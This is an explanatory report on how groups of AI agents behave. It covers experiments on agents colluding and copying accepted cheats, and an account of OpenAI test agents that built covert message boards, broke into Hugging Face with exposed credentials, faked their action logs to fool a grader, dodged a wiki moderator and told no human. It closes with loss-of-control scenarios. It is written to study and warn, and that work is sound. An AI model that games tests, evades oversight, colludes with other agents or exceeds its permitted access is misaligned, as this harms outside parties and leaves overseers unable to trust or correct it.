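If p = 0.1, a copy's chance of finding the answer is 10 per cent with one holder, 57 per cent with eight (1 − 0.9⁸) and 99.9 per cent with 64. The measured average rises much more slowly, partly because p differs between copies. A copy that types a title nobody else would choose finds nothing, however many others have posted the answer. The table below compares the formula with a case in which half the copies look on pages where p is 0.2 and the other half look where nobody writes. The average p is still 0.1, but the rate cannot exceed 50 per cent.

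| Copies | Holders (h) | p = 0.1 for everyone | p = 0.2 for half, 0 for the rest | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 16 | 8 | 57% | 42% | 39% |
| 128 | 64 | 99.9% | 50% | 56% |

With some models, correct answers also get lost among wrong ones. Copies without an answer sometimes post a made-up number, and in groups of 16, copies of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B submitted another copy's wrong number about a fifth of the times they could. Tan and colleagues measured all these behaviours in groups of two and used them to predict how larger groups would behave. Predictions for groups of up to 16 copies were typically within 2 percentage points of the measured rate. With 64 and 128 copies, the typical error was 7 points, and most models colluded more than predicted.

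The extra collusion came largely from copies seeing what others had done. Half the copies in a game read a page before they first have an answer to post. In groups of 64 Gemma copies, these copies later posted their own answers 38 per cent of the time if the page had 16 to 31 notes, and 68 per cent if it had 32 to 63. To check that the page was the cause, Tan and colleagues put real pages from the 64-copy games into games with only two copies. Posting rose from 20 to 63 per cent, close to the 67 per cent in the large groups.

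Notes that gave a Gemma copy the number it needed raised its later posting to 42 per cent, but notes about a different state raised it to 65 per cent. The copies therefore weren't returning a favour, and the result suggests that they were following what looked like local custom, which resembles the permission effect in Vaid's teams. Precedent affected Qwen3-8B differently. In groups of two, 23 of the 72 copies that had found only their own note on a page later stopped using the wiki, while none of the 28 that had found another copy's note did. In large groups, a page rarely lacks notes from other copies, so fewer copies gave up. Tan and colleagues noticed this pattern only after their prediction had failed, so the explanation still needs a separate test.

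Mixing models reduced the collusion because the models tended to choose different titles. Gemma most often used "Construction Employment Share" after the state's name, while Qwen3-8B most often used "construction occupation share", and the wiki counted titles as different even if only their capitalisation differed. Two Gemma copies picked the same title 64 per cent of the time and two Qwen copies 30 per cent, but a Gemma copy and a Qwen copy did so only 5 per cent of the time. A group with eight copies of each model colluded at 60 per cent of its opportunities, below the 66 per cent average of the two single-model groups. However, the group of 16 Qwen copies colluded at 58 per cent, so using only Qwen would have worked just as well as mixing the models.

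These rates come from one artificial game, and real wikis have search boxes and lists of pages, which make it easier for agents to meet. Only open models with at most 32 billion parameters played in groups larger than 64, so the effect of precedent on the strongest models at that scale is unknown. The study shows that copies in separate sandboxes can pass forbidden information to one another without a plan, or even being told that the others exist, as long as they can all write to the same place.

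### Large differences between models

In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model and two small open models cheated more when they saw a cheat that had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so it had understood the problem.

That doesn't make Claude models resistant in general. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52 to 85 per cent of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 15 to 17 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 per cent. The two studies therefore rank the companies in opposite order. They used different cheats and different versions of the models, and a developer who chose a model based on either study could easily find that it cheats more than expected.

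A model can also avoid colluding only because a rule forbids it. Tan and colleagues compared 14 models in groups of 16, with and without a ban on sharing answers. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the ban, but colluded at 55 per cent of opportunities when the instructions left it out. Removing the ban raised collusion in eight models and lowered it in two, including Gemma. The ban itself may have prompted Gemma to collude, but the experiment can't establish that. More capable models did not collude more.

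Some kinds of bad behaviour spread much less easily than cheating. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents a belief and an instruction to spread it, after refining the wording over many rounds to make it as contagious as possible. A love of whales spread more readily than a belief that AI should dominate people. The belief in AI domination took hold among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A short warning about such ideas in each agent's instructions protected the agents almost completely.

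Vaid's agents also had a clear rule in their instructions, but most broke it after seeing a cheat accepted. The difference may be that a cheat helps an agent finish its task, whereas a belief in AI supremacy distracts from it. If so, agents will be most open to bad influence when it makes them look successful.

### Do groups corrupt agents or correct them?

Vaid's results are the best support for the view that groups corrupt their members. The same model with the same instructions went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating after it saw one accepted cheat. Testing that model alone would have missed this. But the presence of other agents was only part of the cause. The sentence about acceptance also made lone agents cheat, and an accepted cheat was influential because an automatic check had passed bad work. Better grading would have removed much of the temptation. The rise in collusion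 between 2 and 16 copies in Tan and colleagues' game is even weaker evidence of corruption, since the behaviour of pairs predicts it almost exactly.

The DeepMind study is the best evidence for the opposite view. Only 38 of the 100 agents noticed the exploit, and 24 of them resisted it without being asked, while 14 cheated. The other 62 might not have split the same way, and another model might not resist at all. In a test of single agents described in *Why did my model do that*, Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle at a substantial rate and DeepSeek v3.2 never did.

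Some agents in a group do resist cheating, but the cheats have an advantage over them. Fourteen agents took 34 problems by cheating without anyone's help, because the system rewarded and published their work automatically. The 24 whistleblowers could succeed only if someone read their complaints and acted on them, and nobody was there to do so. In a group without oversight, honest agents may well identify cheating but fail to stop it.

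Giving agents the power to punish one another wouldn't necessarily help. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated groups in which half the agents were badly behaved and any report led to the immediate removal of the accused. Some of the bad agents had only been trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. In two of three settings, where agents competed for customers or attention, these agents filed false reports against their rivals, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the third, a shared fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, because overfishing by others also cost them fish. A better system tracked how reliable each agent's reports had been and penalised repeated false reports more and more heavily. It was as successful against bad agents but removed about half as many good ones.

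## What happened when OpenAI's agents found ways to communicate?

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing found places to leave messages for one another, although the company had meant them to work alone. In July about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Others left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki between May and July. No researcher designed either group, so these cases are closer than any simulation to a real test of how capable agents behave in a group that nobody is watching.

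Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and written reasoning. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August, on the same day that OpenAI published its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

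### A request for help

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, to measure how good its models were at breaking into software. In each exercise, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and fetch a secret string, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. The instructions allowed agents to use only that flaw. But many exercises are broken because the specified flaw gives no access to the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent are impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22 per cent).

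From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises. Each had its own sandbox, and some had a large enough budget to run for days. The sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. Agents that got stuck searched this service for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents there.

Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its exercise was impossible and used the service to post a request for ideas. Other agents soon found it and began to post too. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

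Agents mostly used the board to discuss exercises that no model had solved. According to OpenAI, these made up 22 per cent of all exercises but 93 per cent of those discussed there. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

The agents that came to the board were not typical of those OpenAI launched. They made up no more than 6 per cent of the total, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, and many had found the board while looking for a way to cheat.

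### A check that did not exist

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of each agent's actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the named flaw. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such grader, but the agents spent days trying to fool one, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

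About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran the same internal research model, and they relied on the same paper, so they were likely to share the mistake. They also had no easy way to test their belief, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer.

Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the imaginary grader to find it in their records. Much of the agents' work on the board went into three projects that would have solved this problem: they tried to swap the test programs for easier ones, alter the records of their own actions, and interfere with the grading.

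### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same exercise as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over. The successor reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything", and it assigned work to hundreds of agents. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Many agents passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that came from the successor, directly or through other agents.

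The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. A job could have an "owner", and other agents could post HOLD, STOP or VETO. In one case, agent B owned a file that its team had placed in shared storage. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only B could write there. D looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, uploaded its copy. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

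The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

New conventions spread much as names did in the naming game, though with more false starts. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody ever used it. Five hours later another agent created one, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. Agents working on the same exercise sent it a few messages. Other agents then copied the idea, and one later mailbox collected 124 entries.

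On 13 July, after an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen of them published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

These habits resemble those of a competent organisation, but it's unclear how much they achieved. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent could not have. But by 13 July the group had found no general way to beat the imaginary grader, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

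### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. On 9 July, agents wanted to know whether they could force a sandbox to restart, and one volunteered to try. It announced the test and then went silent. Ten minutes later, the others concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

The successor later appointed recruiters to find agents that were running out of budget and persuade them to run such tests. One recruit tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result "saves hundreds", and the recruit appears to have gone ahead. A second recruit wrote "Sacrifice rational" after some hesitation. It still had a very large budget but was already poisoned.

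This generosity had limits. Both recruits thought they were unlikely to pass anyway, so they believed they were giving up less than it seems. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Still, Wijk and colleagues saw hardly any bargaining and didn't notice agents using others' work without contributing anything.

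### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at a similar test. It asked the board whether anyone had a login. The next morning an agent called 38148c found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them for everyone.

Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and a third posted an alert and set up a place to organise the work. The share of the board's agents taking part rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It became one of the coordinators, which divided the attack into "lanes" and assigned agents to them. By then about 60 per cent of the board's traffic concerned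 Hugging Face.

The figure of over 90 per cent refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. About 58 per cent of all the agents that ever used the board took part.

According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several places.

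Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The agents hadn't mentioned that their budgets were about to expire, so the researchers think some outside process ended the runs. By early that day, the eleven most important coordinators had all gone.

Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents could still do damage. According to OpenAI's log of events, they downloaded Hugging Face's source code just after midnight on 13 July. Hugging Face shut them out later that day. Some agents mistook the loss of access for a technical fault and decided to wait.

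### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive it found. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain credentials or equipment for general use | 66 |
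| See what was there | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Restart the program it was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100 agents, the main motive was to learn about the grader, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. The researchers didn't have time to check the motive labels in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what drove it, but these two motives would still be the most common even if the labels contained modest errors. OpenAI describes the agents mainly as looking for solutions online. In both accounts the agents wanted to pass a test by cheating, and neither describes any wish to hurt Hugging Face or people in general.

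The agents knew they were breaking the rules. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that their actions were unintended, and they found no agent that believed the attack was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### One honoured veto and no alarm

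A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It chose on ethical grounds not to do either, but it kept using other stolen credentials.

In the clearest case of restraint, an agent that had gained control of somebody's email credentials considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access, and the first agent did not send the email. Judging by its name, the agent that issued the veto was 38148c. It apparently did not object to breaking into a company's computers, since it had found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

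The veto shows that an objection could stop an agent that had asked for objections. But agents also came to treat the board itself as an authority, taking the absence of an objection there as permission. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that the board had no HOLD on using them outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to.

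No agent told a human what was happening. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user," and didn't look for another route. An agent that found a private key in logs called for urgent containment, but it addressed its appeal to the board rather than to a human.

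At Google DeepMind, by contrast, most of the agents that knew about the cheat objected to it. Those agents ran a different model, had a feedback channel, and didn't have to look for a way to cheat before they could join the group. Any of these differences could explain why so few of OpenAI's agents objected.

### What OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several chances to see what was coming. The dates below are from OpenAI's report, with some details from Wijk and colleagues.

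| Date | What agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes asking for a missing file, which others found during training | No recorded response |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | A team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and the board, and advised that the run need not stop |
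| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Investigated, paused some tests, and rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
| 7–8 July | Built new boards | Restarted the tests |
| 10–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Followed up an alert, stopped the tests and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI owned every agent and had the authority to switch them all off. It also had records, and some of its staff had seen the agents' messages. It failed because those staff didn't recognise how serious the messages were, and the people in charge of incident response didn't know enough about them. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the people in charge of incident response weren't aware of the message board's existence or its significance.

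The response in July also cleaned up the server but left the agents able to build new boards. Engineers closed the security holes they had found and erased the messages. They then restarted a test full of impossible exercises, using a model that had been in training while earlier boards were available. The first new board appeared less than a day after the agents began running.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, but it did not know who was behind the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved three days later, and only after an alert about something else. By then, agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

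### How far to trust these accounts

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the seven questions that Wijk and colleagues would cover. It also redacted some details and let them publish at most thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

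The three investigators obtained more complete evidence over three visits. By OpenAI's estimate, the first transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. The final set covered a bit over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board from 7 to 13 July. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), too much for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

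These analysis agents made mistakes that the team sometimes missed for a while. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking label, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, though they never caught it lying. If its summaries are biased, they probably make the attackers look better behaved and better organised than they were.

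In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had altered the record by faking actions or results. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful one might have escaped notice. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless those transcripts came from a different log.

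The agents' reasoning suggests they intended these fakes to fool the grader. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people.

The two accounts agree on the main events but differ in tone. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Agents had been improvising message boards in OpenAI's training runs since May, so only the scale of the attack was new. A second group was using the public internet to communicate at about the same time.

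### The German wiki

OpenAI had given another set of agents research questions to answer by searching the web. They could read web pages but were not supposed to post anything. The agents found a way to post on DSEWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. The researchers who discovered the messages counted 18,000 posts, according to Clark. *Ars Technica* reports in *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* that the agents used 3,700 different names over six weeks.

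Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents made test edits on a wiki page on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DSEWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator noticed what looked like spam and deleted it. Activity increased sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in the following week. Three days into that week, agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages, so they made backup copies and posted a notice telling one another where to find them.

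The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) suggests that company officials learned of the episode much later, so if OpenAI did shut the agents down, it may simply have been ending a routine run.

Most of the messages were about the agents' tasks. The agents, which seem to have been working against a time limit, asked for answers and posted the ones they had. Tan and colleagues later reproduced this behaviour in their quiz. But some posts discussed how to escape OpenAI's restrictions, avoid detection and impersonate the site's moderators.

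The wiki case did little direct harm compared with the attack on Hugging Face. It is more troubling in one respect, because the agents on the wiki noticed that somebody was deleting their messages and took steps to preserve them, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely thought about people.

It isn't known how so many agents reached the same obscure site. Willison suggests that they may have learned about it during training, though OpenAI had not confirmed this when he wrote. Another possibility is that they each found it independently. The researchers who found the posts asked Kimi K3, another company's model, which old wikis an agent in this position could write to. The second wiki program it listed was the software behind DSEWiki. That would help explain why agents tried this type of site, but not why they chose this one.

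The researchers, who included Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents, and published their findings on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said some of the company's investigators wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false.

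Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents had used 12 other sites, and that their activity had begun before the period covered by the original report and continued after it. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described a group of volunteers who had traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, including a high school chemistry class's wiki. Most of these finds were just a handful of posts, and much of the evidence was unconfirmed. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

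### Helpful peers or knowing wrongdoers?

On a charitable reading, these agents were trying to be helpful in a situation their training hadn't prepared them for. They answered strangers' questions, passed on their notes before their budgets ran out, and shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores. OpenAI had trained the internal model to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to unofficial channels. OpenAI correctly writes in its report that "communications between agents are not inherently problematic". If it had connected the agents on purpose and given them exercises they could solve, much of what they did on the board would have been ordinary teamwork.

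OpenAI's own evidence makes this reading harder to accept. Some agents used improvised channels during training, and the training then reinforced the habit, so the emergent behaviour was partly a product of what OpenAI had rewarded. In one run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Cheating also became more common.

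Helpfulness better explains how the group worked together than why it attacked. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the motives table joined to help others, while 97 wanted something from the grader. Helpfulness also made the damage worse, because the agent that found the credentials shared them at once, so hundreds of agents could use them.

The less charitable reading is that the agents knew they were doing wrong and that the group made it seem normal. There is good evidence that they knew, because agents wrote it down. The evidence that the group made it seem normal is more mixed. Reasoning such as "Peers doing it" fits that explanation, and Vaid's experiments showed that agents copy a cheat far more readily once they have seen it accepted. But participation jumped when somebody posted a method that worked, so agents may have joined because the attack had become possible rather than because it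 seemed acceptable.

Some agents had already used unauthorised access before the July board existed. On 13 May, an agent in training used a stranger's exposed login to search Hugging Face for a missing file, apparently on its own initiative. The group may therefore have contributed more to the scale of the attack than to the agents' willingness to attempt it.

To separate the two, someone would have to run the same model on the same impossible exercises, with no board to find, and count how many agents attack an outside company. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the internal model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could no longer use it.

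## Could an unsupervised group of agents escape human control?

OpenAI could have switched off the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had known what they were doing, so this was more clearly a loss of oversight than a loss of control. In a real loss of control, OpenAI might have known what the agents were doing and still been unable to stop them.

Some researchers think groups of agents could escape human control, either suddenly or over many years. In the most dramatic scenario, the group acquires a goal that none of its members has. This is possible in principle, but the main arguments for loss of control don't depend on it.

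### Can a group have an aim that its members lack?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right. To be one, it needs things that work like beliefs and goals, and a way to form them and act on them. Its members don't have to share those beliefs or goals.

A group's decision can differ from what most of its members would decide. For example, three AI agents might have to decide whether to send a file outside their company. They should send it only if the recipient is authorised and the file is not sensitive.

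| | Recipient is authorised | File is not sensitive | Send the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote directly on whether to send the file, they refuse by two to one. If they vote on each condition and then apply the rule, both conditions pass by two to one and they send the file. Each agent has reasoned correctly. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* explains that the inconsistency comes from how majority votes work.

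List and Pettit proved that the same problem can arise under any procedure that treats all members alike and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. Every such procedure gives inconsistent results for some mix of opinions. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes overrule the majority of its members on a question.

However, a group can make a decision without having goals of its own. The group in the example only follows a rule that somebody gave it, whereas an agent in List and Pettit's sense also forms goals and acts on them.

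Some philosophers reject the idea of group agents because it hides what the members are doing. For example, Agent 2 doesn't want the file to go out, so it could falsely vote that the recipient is not authorised. That condition would then fail by two to one, and the group would not send the file. Anyone who treated the group as a single mind would miss that a false vote had decided the outcome.

### A formal test

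In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if treating it as one agent with a goal correctly predicts what it does. This definition avoids the question of whether the group really has beliefs.

The test compares two models of the same system. The detailed model includes every agent, and the simple one replaces several agents with one. A researcher makes a change in the detailed model, makes the matching change in the simple one, and checks that both predict the same outcomes:

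P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V* after change ω(y))

V stands for the variables in the detailed model and V* for those in the simple one. The function τ translates outcomes from the detailed model to the simple one, and ω translates changes. The equation must hold for every change that ω covers. The single agent in the simple model must also do whatever best serves some goal, whatever the circumstances. Any behaviour maximises a goal that scores every outcome equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour sometimes changes with its circumstances.

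Their first example is a common type of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions to get a high score from the critic, and the critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Suppose action A brings a reward 30 per cent of the time and action B 60 per cent. The critic's best predictions are 0.3 and 0.6, so the actor chooses B. If A starts to bring a reward 80 per cent of the time, the critic raises its prediction and the actor switches to A. Neither part aims at the reward, but together they behave like one agent that does.

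This shows that a whole can have an aim that its parts lack, although here engineers designed the parts to work that way. In a second example, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent.

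| How each country decides | Error when countries are treated as agents | Error when assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the citizens' total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Take the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Let one random citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The median vote is the more informative result, because the mathematics guaranteed that the first rule would fit. The same citizens acted much like unified countries when the median vote decided, but not when a random citizen did. If this carries over to AI, developers may be able to influence whether a group acts as one agent by choosing how its members reach decisions.

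The test's result depends on how rationality is defined. Two agents might both gain if they switched to a better option together, but neither does because switching alone wouldn't help. A single agent would make both switches, so the pair fails the test. The pair passes if each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. The test also assumes that the agents have settled into stable strategies, so it doesn't cover groups that are still learning. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying it to language-model agents but haven't done so.

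Under certain conditions, a group provably can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members would change strategy when circumstances change. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies want agents that adapt.

OpenAI's agents came closer to List and Pettit's description than most groups. They kept shared records, divided up long projects and sometimes risked their own tasks for the others. But nearly all of the agents sampled had their own desire to learn about the grader, so the group's aim grew out of theirs. This group is not a convincing example of one with an aim that its members lacked.

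### How a group could escape control

The argument for loss of control has four premises:

1. Groups gain abilities that single agents lack.
2. Groups act faster than people can respond.
3. Groups can persist while individual members come and go.
4. People come to depend on groups and can no longer afford to stop them.

The premises support one another. People can stop a capable, fast group by switching it off, unless it can survive the loss of the agents they find. And if a hospital or an army can't function without the group, the people in charge may leave it running even when they know it is misbehaving.

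The July attack provides some evidence for the first three. Wijk and colleagues say the group did more than its members could have done alone, though Anthropic's bug-hunting agents gained little from coordination. The attacking agents were also fast. They broke deep into Hugging Face in less than a day, while OpenAI took more than a week to discover its own role.

The evidence is mixed on whether the group could persist. It outlasted the agent that started the message board, but it did much less once its main coordinators were gone. It also relied on OpenAI to keep launching new members.

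This case gives the least support to dependence, because OpenAI could stop its tests without losing much. However, the investigators had so much material that they depended on AI to find out what had happened. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, semi-jokingly called their work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. His colleague Ajeya Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a hidden group could tamper with the agents that analyse such records. People might not notice, because those agents already make many innocent mistakes. Dependence could therefore weaken oversight well before society relies on AI for essentials.

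### The sudden version

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first AGI might be a "patchwork" of agents with different skills and tools that pass work to one another, so no single agent would need general ability. Much work on AI safety assumes instead that the first AGI will be a single system.

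Such a group could improve abruptly even if none of its members improved. Suppose a project needs ten different skills, and the agents find a suitable partner for each one with probability p. The chance that they find all ten is p¹⁰, which is about 3 per cent when p is 0.7, 35 per cent when p is 0.9, and 90 per cent when p is 0.99. Better directories and common message formats could raise p enough to take a group from almost always failing to almost always succeeding.

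A group that suddenly becomes more capable might remain under human control and use its new abilities as people intended. The danger is that people would have set their safeguards for a much weaker group and might have little time to replace them. If the agents were then cheating, competing for resources or reacting to one another in a loop, they could do serious damage before anyone understood what had changed.

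### The gradual version

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a world with many powerful AI systems and no single one in charge. Companies replace their managers with AI because automated companies make decisions faster and earn more. These companies increasingly trade with one another, and people lose track of what the companies are producing and why. Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need to survive. If one company held back, a competitor would take its place, so fixing or removing any single AI system wouldn't stop the process.

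*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people partly because employers need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI meets these needs instead, institutions have less reason to take account of what people want, even if every AI system obeys its owner.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes and property might not protect people, because AI would also change politics and culture. People could then lose influence in several areas at once, and losses in one would make it harder to resist losses in another. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about institutions that can adapt, and no experiment with a few hundred agents can test it. It also depends less on interaction between agents than Critch's story does, since many separate AI workers could have much the same effect.

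Suppose a supermarket chain uses agents to order food, its suppliers use agents to set prices, and hauliers use agents to plan deliveries. After ten years, no employee knows how to do these jobs. The managers can still switch off the agents, but if they did, the shelves would be empty within days. The companies now depend on the agents too much to switch them off, even though the agents never resisted human control.

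### Loss of control without malice

Neither version requires the agents to hate people or share a single aim. The agents in a patchwork could have many different owners and purposes, and Critch's companies compete with one another.

A program can escape its maker's control without having an aim. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program to measure the size of the internet. It spread much faster than he expected and disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Morris considered releasing a second worm to stop the first, but realised he could no longer contain it.

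Administrators at several universities analysed the worm overnight and told others to disconnect their machines, so people regained the control that Morris had lost. Capable agents might change their plans in response to such measures, which a worm can't do.

### Is coordination too fragile?

Groups of agents waste a great deal of effort. Collaborations on Moltbook mostly failed, and OpenAI's agents often duplicated or overwrote one another's work. The security company Recorded Future reports in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions investigators recovered from the attack led nowhere, but that the agents needed only a few successes.

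If each attempt at a break-in has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Agents can make 300 attempts with little effort, so even a group that is bad at break-ins can be dangerous.

The same arithmetic makes it hard for a group to stay hidden. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, 300 actions will set off at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Fragile coordination is therefore a much better defence against a long secret operation than against a quick attack. Cotra told Patel that on 19 July agents were "really loud" after they gained administrator access to the computers they were running on, and OpenAI's security team soon shut them down. But an alarm helps only if someone understands it, and OpenAI had missed the significance of several earlier ones.

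### Can people just switch off the computers?

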